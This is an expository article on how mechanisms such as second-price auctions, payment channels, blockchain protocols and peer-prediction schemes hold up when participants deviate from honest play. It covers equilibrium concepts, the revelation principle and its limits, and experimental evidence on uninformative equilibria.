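# Robustness of mechanisms to rational and adversarial deviations from honest play

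## Mechanisms, strategies and deviations

A mechanism is a set of rules by which several participants reach a joint outcome. Examples include auctions, elections and the protocols by which computers on a network agree on a shared record. The rules specify which messages or actions are available to each participant and how their choices determine the outcome. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that constructs such rules. Nisan notes in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that its engineering outlook is rather unusual in economics. The designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about.

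The designer of a mechanism does not know what the participants want and cannot make them reveal it. So a mechanism usually comes with a recommended way of taking part, which the literature calls honest, and the designer needs some reason to expect that people will follow it. A mechanism is robust if it keeps working when people consider deviating from honest play, either because deviating does not benefit them or because it does not harm the others. Economists, cryptographers and researchers in distributed computing have all tried to define this idea precisely, often for quite different kinds of deviation.

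An agent's type is its private information, such as what an item is worth to it. Its payoff is a number that measures how much it likes the outcome. A strategy is a plan that specifies what the agent does for each type it might have and in every situation it may face. In *SoK*, a survey of game theory in cryptocurrency security, Azouvi and Hicks (2019) treat a computer protocol as the recommended strategy and deviations as the other strategies an agent could play.

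### The second-price auction

Suppose one item is for sale. Ann values it at 10 and Ben at 7, and neither knows the other's value. A bidder's payoff is value minus price if she wins and zero if she loses. The obvious rule is that the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Under that rule, Ann gains nothing by bidding 10, since she would pay exactly what the item is worth to her. She would like to bid just over 7, but she has to guess Ben's value. Giving the item free to the highest bidder is worse, because everyone would then bid an enormous number.

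In 1961 William Vickrey described a solution in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ann can now bid 10, and no other bid would be better for her, whatever Ben does. Bonanno (2015), in the textbook *Game Theory*, proves this by considering Ben's possible bids case by case.

Suppose Ben bids below 10, for instance 7. If Ann bids 10, she wins, pays 7 and gains 3. The result is the same if she bids 8 or 50. If she bids 6, she loses the item and gains nothing. So no other bid does better than 10, and some do worse.

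Now suppose Ben bids more than 10, say 12. If Ann bids 10, or anything else below 12, she loses and gets zero. If she bids 13, she wins the item but pays 12, which leaves her 2 worse off than if she had not bid. If Ben bids exactly 10, Ann gets zero whether she wins or loses. Ben should bid 7 for the same reason, since against Ann's bid of 10 he could win only by paying 10, a loss of 3.

The argument works because Ann's bid settles whether she wins but not what she pays when she does. Bidding one's value is therefore a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other agents do. In symbols, write $s_i$ for agent $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else, $t$ for the list of all types and $u_i$ for the payoff. Then $s_i$ is dominant if

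$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}; t) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i', s_{-i}; t)$$

for every alternative $s_i'$, every $s_{-i}$ and every $t$.

This is about as strong a guarantee as game theory offers, but it depends on several assumptions. The proof only compares one bid by Ann with another, so it does not cover Ann submitting several bids under false names. It also assumes that the seller is honest. A seller who could see the bids first could add a fake bid of 9.99 and charge Ann that instead of 7. Finally, the proof assumes that the bidders make no payments outside the auction. If Ann pays Ben 1 to bid zero, she wins the item, pays the seller nothing and ends up with 9 instead of 3, Ben gets 1 instead of nothing, and the seller loses 7.

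The remaining premise is that the bidder is "selfish and greedy", meaning that she cares only about winning and her own price. Bonanno states the theorem only for such a bidder. A spiteful Ben, who wants Ann to pay as much as possible, can bid 9 instead of 7 against her bid of 10. He still loses, at no cost to himself, but her gain falls from 3 to 1. A generous Ben would bid low instead. Bonanno calls selfishness "typically, an unwarranted assumption" and adds that game theorists sometimes make it without noticing.

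### Weaker kinds of equilibrium

Many mechanisms have no dominant strategies, so much of the literature uses weaker solution concepts. These keep the inequality above but change which strategies the other agents are assumed to play.

A strategy profile (a list of strategies, one per agent) is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the second-price auction, honest bidding by both Ann and Ben is a Nash equilibrium, but so is the profile in which Ben bids 20 and Ann bids 0. Ben wins and pays nothing, so he cannot do better, and Ann could win only by paying 20 for an item worth 10 to her. The item therefore goes to the person who values it less. Proving that a profile is a Nash equilibrium is thus a much weaker result than proving dominance.

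Agents who do not know one another's types have to weigh the possibilities. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium each agent's strategy maximises its expected payoff, given its own type and its beliefs about the types of the others, on the assumption that the others follow their own equilibrium strategies:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i}); t)\,\big|\,t_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s_i'(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i}); t)\,\big|\,t_i\big].$$

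For example, consider the auction in which the winner pays her own bid. Suppose both bidders believe that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20, and that Ben bids half his value. If Ann, whose value is 10, bids $b$, up to 10, she wins with probability $b/10$. Her expected payoff is $(10-b)\,b/10$, which is largest at $b = 5$, so she too should bid half her value. This equilibrium depends on the bidders' beliefs. Models usually assume that all agents start from one commonly known probability distribution over types, which Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) describe as a strong assumption.

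Honest play is an ex post equilibrium if it is best for each agent under every possible combination of types, provided that the others also play honestly. Roughly, no agent who later learned everyone's type would regret having been honest. Every dominant-strategy equilibrium is an ex post equilibrium, and every ex post equilibrium is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium whatever the agents believe about each other's types. A game with finitely many types and actions always has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if agents may randomise, but some games have no ex post equilibrium, and therefore no dominant-strategy equilibrium.

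The proviso that others play honestly matters when agents move one after another. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, give an example in which the bidders in a second-price auction announce their bids publicly and in turn. Suppose Ann bids first, and Ben plans to bid 9 if she bids exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. If Ann bids her true value of 10, she pays 9 and gains 1. If she bids 11, she pays nothing and gains 10, so honest bidding is no longer dominant for her. It is still an ex post equilibrium, because Ann has no reason to misreport if Ben bids his own value, whatever it is.

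One might reply that nobody would bid as Ben does here, and that ex post equilibrium is good enough. Designers have a practical reason to hope so, because dominant strategies can require far more communication. Dobzinski and colleagues show this for auctions of many different items where a higher price for one item never reduces a bidder's demand for the others. When all messages are public, the communication needed to allocate the items efficiently grows polynomially with the number of items in ex post equilibrium, but exponentially in dominant strategies.

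### Plans and histories

Ben's peculiar plan is a strategy in the full sense because it covers bids that Ann might never make. In a game where agents move in sequence, much of the trouble comes from what strategies prescribe after moves that may never be made. In the standard small example, which Bonanno also uses, a firm decides whether to enter a market where another firm, the incumbent, has a monopoly. If the first firm enters, the incumbent either starts a price war or shares the market. Payoffs are profits in millions of dollars.

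```
Entrant
├── stays out ................... entrant 1, incumbent 5
└── enters → Incumbent
             ├── fights ......... entrant 0, incumbent 0
             └── shares ......... entrant 2, incumbent 2
```

This game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares. In the other, the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant, expecting this, stays out. The incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight as long as the entrant stays out, so the plan can be part of a Nash equilibrium. But if the entrant did come in, the incumbent would get 0 from fighting and 2 from sharing, so it would share, and the threat to fight is not credible. Game theorists often exclude equilibria of this kind by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the strategies must form an equilibrium from every point in the tree onwards, including points that nobody reaches when everyone follows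 the plan. Only the equilibrium in which the entrant enters and the incumbent shares is subgame perfect.

Suppose the designer wants the entrant to stay out and calls that honest. "Stays out" is then an honest history, the sequence of actions that results when everyone complies. It does not determine a strategy profile, because the incumbent could plan either to fight or to share if the entrant came in, and both plans lead to the same history. An entrant that deviates gets 0 instead of 1 if the incumbent would fight, and 2 if it would share. Whether the deviation pays therefore can't be determined until the incumbent's response is specified, even though that response never occurs under honest play.

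Real protocols leave this gap open surprisingly often. Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols*, found it in payment channels. In a payment channel, two parties lock coins in a joint account on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together), pay each other privately by signing updated balances, and publish only the final balance. The intended behaviour in such protocols is a single path through the game tree, such as both parties agreeing to close the channel, and it does not specify what a party does once the other has deviated.

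The Lightning Network, the main system of this kind for Bitcoin, does include a threat against cheating. If one party publishes an outdated balance, the other has a set time in which to take all the coins in the channel. But this requires another transaction, and the victim alone pays the fee for it. As with the incumbent, the threat is therefore credible only if the cheater's coins are worth more than the fee.

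### Rational and Byzantine agents

The deviators considered so far are rational in the sense that they deviate exactly when doing so raises the payoff the analyst has assigned to them. In security research, as Azouvi and Hicks explain, an adversary instead aims to break some property of the system, and researchers normally don't consider how much the adversary would value success. Ideally, a protocol should withstand any adversary, perhaps subject to limits on computing power.

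The corresponding term in distributed computing is the Byzantine agent, which may do anything. The name comes from a puzzle about soldiers who must agree on whether to attack or retreat although some of them are traitors, but the term also covers a machine that crashes or runs faulty software, and a sensible person whose aims the analyst failed to guess. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of early file-sharing networks. Sharing gained a user no files and carried some risk of a lawsuit, so on the obvious payoffs nobody should have shared. Almost 70 percent of users on the Gnutella network shared nothing, but the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Halpern suggests that they may have enjoyed providing everybody's music.

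Rational and Byzantine agents call for different guarantees. Halpern gives the example of a group at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2; if anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No rational agent leaves, alone or with others, because leaving reduces their payoff from 2 to 1. But if a single participant walks out by mistake or in anger, everyone who stays gets 0. Some analyses therefore cover both kinds of agent at once. *TRAP* (2021), for example, aims to build a protocol for agreement among computers that withstands a coalition of rational and Byzantine members.

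### The parts of a robustness claim

Any claim that a mechanism is robust involves four choices, explicitly or implicitly: which strategy counts as honest, which deviations to compare with it, who deviates and with what aim, and what to prove about the comparison. The examples above differ on nearly all of these.

| Setting | Honest strategy | Deviations compared | Who deviates, and why | What one can prove |
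|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, sealed bids | Bid one's value | Any other single bid | One bidder, for own surplus | No gain, whatever the others bid |
| Second-price auction, public bids in turn | Bid one's value | Any other single bid | One bidder, for own surplus | No gain, if the others bid their values |
| Market entry | Enter; share if entry occurs | Any other plan | One firm, for profit | No gain, from any point in the tree |
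| Bargaining table | Stay | Leave | Any group, for own payoff | No deviator gains; those who stay may lose everything |

Whether a strategy looks safe can depend on which property is proved. Rain and colleagues separate two properties: honest agents never suffer a loss, and rational agents have no reason to deviate. They illustrate the difference with an earlier, rather crude model of closing a payment channel, in which each party may cooperate, close the channel alone, or ignore the matter. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because each party gets 1 and neither can do better. But a party who cooperates gets −1 if the other ignores her. Closing alone never yields less than 0, but it is not an equilibrium for both parties to do so, because each gets ½ and either could get 1 by switching to cooperation. In this model no pair of strategies has both properties.

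A proof can also show that an agent loses at least some amount δ by deviating from honest play. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) measures this loss because agents may be dishonest out of spite or revenge, motives that the modelled payoffs omit. An agent that values spite or revenge at less than δ will still play honestly.

"Incentive compatible" generally means that honest play is an equilibrium, but the kind of equilibrium varies by author. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) uses "truthful" to refer to ex post equilibrium, while Vickrey's result for sealed bids concerns dominant strategies. Azouvi and Hicks report a line of work on Bitcoin in which "incentive compatibility" means only that agents do better by taking part than by not taking part.

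## Choosing which strategy counts as honest

The rules of a mechanism do not determine which strategy is honest, so a claim that honest play beats its alternatives has no content until someone specifies the honest strategy. Theorists call the bare rules a game form, which consists of the strategies open to each player and the outcome of each combination of strategies. Vlek observes in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on a classic result about voting, that a game form does not specify an honest strategy, so there is no such thing as manipulating a game form. Analysts label a strategy honest on several grounds, which often agree but sometimes pick out different strategies.

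### Grounds for the label

The most familiar reason to call a strategy honest is that it is truthful. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, describes strategic voting as getting a preferred outcome by misrepresenting one's preferences. If voters rank the candidates, an honest ballot is the voter's real ranking. This works well when a message describes the agent's type, but many messages don't. Under approval voting, for instance, a voter marks as many candidates as she likes and the candidate with the most marks wins. A voter who likes Xavier best, then Yolanda, then Zoe can mark Xavier alone, or Xavier and Yolanda, without misrepresenting anything.

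Truthfulness can also apply to actions other than bidding. In *Strategy-Proof and Non-Wasteful Multi-Unit Auction via Social Network*, Kawasaki, Barrot and colleagues (2019) study auctions in which news of the sale spreads from buyer to buyer. They treat a buyer's followers as part of her type, so an honest buyer bids her value and passes the news to all her followers, even though each is a potential competitor.

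In research on blockchains, the honest strategy is usually whatever the published protocol prescribes. *PREStO* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras, 2019), a framework for comparing blockchain protocols, models a strategy as a function from the state of the network to an action. It uses $d$ for the default strategy of following the protocol and calls any other strategy deviant or adversarial. It defines a protocol as incentive compatible if, from any starting state, no participant does better in the long run by departing from $d$ while everyone else follows it.

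If honest play is defined as following the protocol document, anyone can look up the honest strategy, but editing the document changes who is honest. Participants in Bitcoin sometimes receive two competing versions of the ledger backed by equal amounts of computing work, and under the protocol they keep the one they saw first. Leonardos and colleagues discuss a proposal that they choose at random instead. A participant who chooses at random is adversarial under the existing rule but would be honest under the proposed one.

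An analyst can also choose as the reference a strategy that gives the participants the best joint outcome. In auctions where blockchain users bid for space in a block, some definitions of collusion measure it against truthful bids, and others against the bids that maximise the joint payoff of the users and the miner. Several strategies often achieve the best joint outcome. When the winner of an auction pays her own bid, the price only moves money from her to the seller, so their joint payoff is her value for the item. If all bidders bid the same fraction of their values, the item goes to the person who values it most, and the joint payoff is as large as it can be whether that fraction is a half or nine tenths.

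In their analysis of payment channels, Rain and colleagues name two intended, or honest, histories for closing a channel. Either one party closes it alone by publishing the latest balance, or one party proposes a fair split and the other signs. Any strategies that lead to one of these histories count as honest.

In the same model, the intended history can differ from the one with the best joint outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben each own 5 of the 10 coins in a channel. Ann tries to cheat Ben of 2 coins by proposing to close the channel with 7 for herself and 3 for him. Ben doesn't sign. He then suggests an ordinary payment of 2 to Ann, as part of a deal that benefits both slightly, and she agrees. The fair balance is now 7 to 3, so Ben signs the pending proposal. Both benefit from the deal as well as from closing the channel, so they get more than in the honest history, where Ann proposes a fair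 split and Ben signs at once.

When the attempted theft and the later payment match like this, Rain and colleagues find that only histories of this kind are subgame perfect, which excludes the honest history. They respond that Ann and Ben could have reached the same result by making the payment first and then closing honestly, and they go on to study a reduced game that doesn't allow payments after a closing attempt. This is reasonable, but it makes the honest history subgame perfect by changing the game. The other honest history, in which one party closes alone and has to wait for her coins, is also subgame perfect in the reduced game but not in the full one.

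### The revelation principle

Economists can make truth the honest strategy even where a mechanism's original messages were not statements about types. They replace the mechanism with a direct mechanism, in which each agent reports its type. The revelation principle justifies this replacement. In the version that Phade and Anantharam (2021) state in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*, if some mechanism produces a given rule from types to outcomes in equilibrium, then a direct mechanism produces the same rule in an equilibrium where everyone reports truthfully. The principle holds for both Bayes-Nash equilibrium and dominant strategies.

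To prove it, take any mechanism and let $g(m_1,\dots,m_n)$ be the outcome when the agents send messages $m_1,\dots,m_n$. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be equilibrium strategies, so that agent $i$ with type $t_i$ sends the message $s_i(t_i)$.

1. Build a direct mechanism that works like a mediator. Each agent reports a type $r_i$, true or not. The mediator computes the message $s_i(r_i)$ that an agent of that type would have sent, and applies the old rule $g$ to these messages.

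2. If everyone reports truthfully, the messages are $s_1(t_1),\dots,s_n(t_n)$. These are the same messages as in the old equilibrium, so the outcome is the same too.

3. Suppose agent $i$ reports $r_i$ instead of $t_i$ while the others are truthful. The outcome is $g(s_i(r_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i}))$. The agent could have had exactly this outcome in the old mechanism by sending the message $s_i(r_i)$.

4. Since the old strategies were an equilibrium, sending that message could not have been an improvement:

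$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(g(s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i})); t)\,\big|\,t_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(g(s_i(r_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i})); t)\,\big|\,t_i\big].$$

The left side is the agent's expected payoff from a truthful report and the right side is its expected payoff from a false one, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism. The argument for dominant strategies is nearly the same. Whatever the other agents report, the mediator turns their reports into messages they could have sent in the original mechanism, and $s_i(t_i)$ was a best reply to all such messages.

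For example, suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the winner pays her own bid, and each bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1. In lecture slides at the University of Toronto, Shah states that bidding half one's value is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, as it is when values range from 0 to 20.

In the direct version, Ann reports a value and the auctioneer bids half of it on her behalf. If she reports $r$, she wins with probability $r$ and pays $r/2$ if she does, so her expected gain is $r(v - r/2)$, which is largest at $r = v$. With a value of 0.6, she expects to gain 0.18 from reporting truthfully, 0.175 from reporting 0.5 and 0.16 from reporting 0.8. If she shades her report to 0.3 out of habit, the auctioneer halves it again and bids 0.15, and her expected gain falls to 0.135.

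A designer can search only the direct mechanisms, which are far fewer than all possible mechanisms. If no direct mechanism with truthful reports achieves some goal, then no mechanism achieves it in equilibrium. But the direct mechanism is built from the old equilibrium, so it relies on everything that equilibrium depended on. Suppose a third bidder with the same distribution of values joins, and the auctioneer still bids half of each report. If the other two are truthful, Ann's expected gain is now $r^2(v - r/2)$, which is largest when she exaggerates her value by a third, provided that this keeps her report at or below 1. With a value of 0.6, she does better by reporting 0.8.

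### What the proof assumes

The proof looks almost too simple to fail, but several of its steps depend on assumptions that real settings can violate.

The revelation principle assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992, is a leading alternative account of how people judge risks. Roughly, people act on a distorted version of the chance of getting at least a given gain, and treat losses similarly. Phade and Anantharam show by example that the revelation principle can fail for such people.

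Their example has two players, each mildly keen with probability ½, averse with probability ⅜ or very keen with probability ⅛. The designer can choose a sure outcome or one of two gambles, $a$ and $b$, and wants to pick the sure outcome if at least one player is very keen and otherwise toss a fair coin between $a$ and $b$. In the direct mechanism, a mildly keen player who tells the truth gets a lottery worth 5.6993 to her. If she claims to be very keen, she gets the sure outcome, worth 5.816, so she lies. Changing what happens when both players are mildly keen can raise the value of telling the truth to at most 5.7993, which is still below 5.816.

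The designer can give mildly keen players two messages, one that favours $a$ and one that favours $b$, and have each player toss a private coin to decide which to send. This achieves the designer's goal with the right probabilities. Each message is worth 5.8243 to the player who sends it, which is more than the sure outcome is worth, and Phade and Anantharam check that no type of player gains by deviating.

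The lottery in the direct mechanism is an even mixture of the lotteries attached to these two messages. Someone who maximises expected utility would value an even mixture of two lotteries worth 5.8243 each at 5.8243, but these players value it at 5.6993. The proof therefore fails at the step where the mediator takes over the player's coin toss, because the player no longer knows how the coin fell when she weighs her chances. Phade and Anantharam restore the principle for Bayes-Nash equilibrium by having the operator of the mechanism toss the coins first, tell each player her own result in private, and only then collect the reports. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, whatever message a player receives. On their reading, the players were willing to reveal their types but wanted to know something that the other player did not.

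With these preferences, a player may also prefer to deviate from a dominant strategy when she is unsure what the others will do. In another example from the same paper, a truthful report gives a player a gamble she values at 2, whatever the other player reports, and a false report gives her 1.99 for certain. Truth-telling is therefore dominant in the usual sense. But if she thinks the other player's two possible reports are equally likely, truth-telling gives her a mixture of gambles that she values at only 1.9851, so she prefers to lie. Phade and Anantharam therefore define a stricter notion of dominance, which requires a strategy to be best against every belief about what the others will do. The two notions are equivalent for agents who maximise expected utility.

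The mediator must also not change the agents' information or options. Kawasaki and colleagues discuss both conditions for their auction on a social network. In that auction, the seller does not know about buyers whom news of the sale never reached, whereas a direct mechanism formally collects a report from everyone. To keep the comparison fair, they allow only buyers who received the news to win anything.

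The condition on options can fail because, in many settings, an agent cannot imitate every other type, and a mediator can then give a liar options she would not otherwise have. Suppose an employer wants to hire people of skill level 2 or 3 but not level 1. Anyone can pass the test for her own level or, by cramming, the test one level up. If the employer hires only people who pass the level 3 test, level 2 applicants can cram for it and level 1 applicants cannot reach it, so she gets the people she wants. She cannot get this result from a mechanism in which applicants present their true level, because she would have to hire everyone who presents as level 2, and level 1 applicants can do that too. The mediator in the proof would turn a claim to be level 2 into a level 3 pass, so a level 1 applicant who made that claim would get a pass she could not earn herself.

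In 1986, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont identified the condition that excludes such cases. If type $x$ can pass for type $y$, and type $y$ can pass for type $z$, then $x$ must be able to pass for $z$. Kawasaki and colleagues point out that their auction satisfies this condition. Buyers can hide followers but can't invent them, so a buyer who could hide some followers and then some more could also hide them all at once.

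The proof also compares mechanisms only by their outcomes, which is a mistake if the designer uses the messages as data. Suppose a shop posts a price of 0.3 to buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. The owner learns only that 70 percent of them buy. In the direct version, each buyer reports her value and gets the item for 0.3 if that value is at least 0.3. Sales are the same, but the owner now sees the whole distribution of values. Revenue per buyer at a price of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so the owner can work out that raising the price to 0.5 would increase revenue per buyer from 0.21 to 0.25.

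Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, study designers who learn in this way. They replace the usual theorem with the fictitious revelation principle, which pairs a direct mechanism with a filter. Agents report truthfully and the outcome depends on their reports, but the designer sees only a coarser or noisier version of them. For the shop, the filter would show only whether each value is at least 0.3. Feng and Liu prove that every incentive compatible mechanism can be represented this way, with the same outcomes and the same information for the designer. The converse is true if the filter is deterministic, but can fail if it is random. A false report in the direct mechanism then gives an agent a lottery over messages, whereas in a real mechanism she could pick the message in that lottery that suits her best.

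They then examine which mechanisms a designer would keep using after seeing the data. They call a mechanism stable if it is optimal under at least one distribution of types that fits the messages it generates. The price of 0.3 is stable because, given what the owner has observed, the 70 percent who buy could value the item at exactly 0.3 and the rest could value it at zero. Any posted price can be stable when values are uniform, so the test is weak.

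Feng and Liu therefore also require the mechanism to remain stable if a little accurate information leaks out. Suppose the owner learns that 1 percent of buyers have values between 0.3 and 0.31. She then knows that 69 percent would still buy at 0.31, which would raise revenue from 0.21 to about 0.214, so the price of 0.3 fails the requirement. Under mild conditions on the distribution of values, a posted price passes exactly when no slightly different price would earn more. With uniform values, only 0.5 passes. If revenue has two peaks, however, a shop can stay at the lower one, and an analyst who assumed truthful reports to the owner could not explain why.

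The last premise is the usual convention, which Phade and Anantharam follow, that a mechanism implements a rule if at least one of its equilibria produces it. Their proof carries that equilibrium over to the direct mechanism but doesn't rule out others, so it doesn't guarantee that agents will settle on the truthful one. Even when truth-telling is a dominant strategy, it may not be the only one. Kawasaki and colleagues consider two simple mechanisms, one that sells only to the seller's own contacts and one that gives the goods away to the first comers. In both, bidding one's value and telling all one's followers about the sale is a dominant strategy, but so is bidding one's value and telling nobody. Under the mechanism they propose instead, a buyer who tells nobody can pay more when at least two units are for sale. In their example, she pays 9 if she passes on the news and 10 if she doesn't.

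### From an honest history to an honest strategy

The revelation principle is of little help in analysing a protocol as it stands, particularly if its designers have described only an intended course of events. As in the market-entry game, several strategy profiles can lead to the same history, and Rain and colleagues call each of them an extended strategy of that history. They illustrate this with the following game, here with Ann and Ben as the players.

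```
Ann
├── a ........................... Ann 2, Ben 2
└── b → Ben
        ├── c ................... Ann 3, Ben 1
        └── d → Ann
                ├── e ........... Ann 1, Ben 1
                └── f → Ben
                        ├── g ... Ann 0, Ben 1
                        └── i ... Ann 0, Ben 2
```

Suppose the honest history is that Ann plays $a$ and the game ends. Ann's strategy must also specify whether she would play $e$ or $f$ if she got that far, and Ben's must specify a choice at each of his two turns. That makes eight extended strategies, all with the same honest history. In four of them, Ben would answer $b$ with $c$, so Ann would get 3 instead of 2 by deviating. In the other four, he would answer with $d$, so she would get at most 1 by deviating.

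Subgame perfection doesn't settle this question, though it settled a similar one in the market-entry game, where the incumbent would have hurt itself by carrying out its threat. Ben gets 1 if he plays $c$. He also gets 1 if he plays $d$, because Ann will then choose $e$, since after $f$ Ben would play $i$ and leave her with 0. Both moves are rational for him, so whether the honest history survives depends on how he breaks the tie.

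An analyst can easily miss this by using a common shortcut, which is to write each player's complete plans in a table and repeatedly delete the weakly dominated ones. A plan is weakly dominated if another plan never does worse and sometimes does better. In this game, the shortcut first removes Ann's plan to play $b$ and then $f$, along with all of Ben's plans except $d$ followed by $i$. Ann's best remaining plan is $a$, so the honest history looks like the only sensible result. Rain and colleagues object that this discards Ben's choice of $c$ for a payoff of 2 that he would get only if Ann made a mistake. They instead use subgame perfection, which keeps both possibilities.

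Their own definition of a secure history is still fairly permissive. It requires an extended strategy under which honest players never lose, one that is subgame perfect, and one from which no group smaller than the full set of players can increase its total payoff by deviating, but these may be three different strategies. Which one the players have in mind can matter to someone considering a deviation, although they argue that it does not matter because all three agree along the honest history. In the game above, the history in which Ann plays $a$ meets all three requirements, because nobody's payoff is ever negative and Ben could answer $b$ with $d$. It therefore counts as secure, even though $c$ is an equally rational answer for Ben and would make $b$ the better choice for Ann.

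The security of a payment channel depends almost entirely on what the parties would do if one of them deviated, which honest play does not reveal. Suppose again that Ann and Ben own 5 coins each, and that an outdated balance gave Ann 8 and Ben 2. If Ann publishes the outdated balance and Ben does nothing, she gains 3. If he notices in time and claims the whole channel, she loses 5, and he gains 5 minus the transaction fee. As long as Ann is honest, the history is the same whether Ben checks the blockchain every hour or never looks at it. To prove that the fair split is safe in the game without later payments, Rain and colleagues have to specify a vigilant strategy, including actions that are never taken when both parties are honest. In this strategy, each party punishes the publication of an outdated balance, Ann closes the channel alone if Ben ignores her fair proposal, and Ben closes it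 alone if her proposal is unfair.

A designer can also use this freedom to look for better responses to deviations while keeping the honest history unchanged. Inertial mining is one such proposal for Bitcoin.

### Objections to the word

"Honest" is a word of praise, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that. In Leonardos and colleagues' definition, $d$ is one marked element in a set of strategies, and every theorem about it would still hold if $d$ were called "default". The word's connotations can mislead. Ann deceives nobody when she bids half of what an item is worth to her in an auction where the winner pays her own bid. Leonardos and colleagues remark that a potential adversary in Bitcoin could simply be a rational participant. In the payment channel, a history that begins with a move labelled as cheating leaves both parties better off than the honest history does.

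The definition of incentive compatibility requires a strategy with a fixed label, such as "honest", because it is an inequality with that strategy on one side. People usually defend such a label by saying that there is otherwise nothing to deviate from, but some results in the field do not need one. Gibbard derived his theorem on voting from a more general one about game forms, in which no strategy counts as honest. He proved that if a game form without randomisation guarantees each player a dominant strategy, whatever the players' utilities are, then either one player controls the outcome or at most two outcomes are possible. He uses the label only when he turns to voting, where a dominant strategy that differs from the voter's true ranking would already be a manipulation.

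The choice of which strategy counts as honest can determine whether a claim about a mechanism is true. For example, with two bidders and uniformly distributed values, an auction in which the winner pays her own bid is Bayes-Nash incentive compatible if honesty means bidding half one's value, but not if it means bidding one's full value, because a bidder who did so would never gain anything.

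## Whether agents settle on the honest equilibrium

A proof that honest play is an equilibrium does not show that agents will play it. If the mechanism has another equilibrium, as the second-price auction does, they may play that one instead, especially if it leaves them better off.

Suppose a website pays Ann and Ben to rate restaurants and cannot check their answers. They visit a restaurant and each forms a good or bad impression, both equally likely, and their impressions match 80 percent of the time. The site pays each of them 1 if their reports agree and nothing otherwise. If Ben reports truthfully, Ann earns 0.8 on average by doing the same, 0.5 by always answering "good" and 0.2 by reporting the opposite of what she thinks, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium. But if Ben always answers "good", Ann earns 1 by always answering "good" too, and less by doing anything else, so this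 is also an equilibrium. Both earn more than they would by reporting truthfully and neither has to visit the restaurant, but their reports contain no information about it.

Economists call schemes of this kind peer prediction, because they pay people for reports that help predict other people's reports. An equilibrium is uninformative if its reports do not depend on what anyone observed. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, note that every peer-prediction scheme has at least one such equilibrium. They also cite a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings about schemes with two raters, one task and two possible impressions. If such a scheme collects only the impressions and makes truthful reporting an equilibrium, it also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

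### How people play

Nolan Miller and his co-authors proposed the first peer-prediction mechanism in 2005 and argued that the truthful equilibrium would probably be focal, meaning the one that people expect each other to choose. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In their game, each player secretly receives a candy, either M&M's or gummy bears, from a house whose mix of candies is unknown. A clown then asks each player which candy it was and pays according to everyone's claims. The instructions allowed players to claim either candy. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds and could not talk, but saw a summary of earlier claims.

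The experiment used four payment rules, all with a truthful equilibrium. Payoffs are in dollars per round.

| Payment rule | Truth pays | Uninformative equilibrium pays | Where games ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | 0.91 | 1.50 (all M&M's) or 1.20 (all gummy bears) | About 46% all M&M's, 5% truthful |
| Agreeing on either candy pays the same | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% all gummy bears, under 4% truthful |
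| Agreeing with everyone is not an equilibrium | 0.90 | 1.50 for three players, 0.90 for the fourth | Under 5% uninformative with fixed claims, none truthful |
| Agreeing with everyone pays very little | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% all M&M's, none truthful |

Under the second rule, the payoffs gave players no reason to prefer one candy over another. They settled on gummy bears because these were slightly more common, and several said afterwards that they had done so deliberately.

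The last two rules stopped most players from coordinating on a uniform answer, but no game under either reached the truthful equilibrium. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they could not work out what the rule rewarded. So giving the truthful equilibrium a higher payoff than the obvious uninformative ones was not enough to make people report truthfully.

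Gao and colleagues also paid 411 people a flat 0.90 per round, whatever they claimed, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round. The comparison somewhat favours flat pay, because these people played alone and learning which candy they had took no effort. A restaurant critic on flat pay might write the review without eating the meal. Shnayder and colleagues mention an experiment by Faltings and others in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem, and suggest that the large number of possible answers made it harder to coordinate on one.

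### Making uninformative agreement worthless

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to remove the reward for always giving the same answer, if raters do several tasks. Ann and Ben still each earn 1 for agreeing about a restaurant they both rated, but each loses 1 if Ann's report on a second restaurant matches Ben's report on a third. If both always answer "good", each earns 1 − 1 = 0. If both are truthful, they agree about the shared restaurant 80 percent of the time and their reports on the other two match 50 percent of the time, so each earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average.

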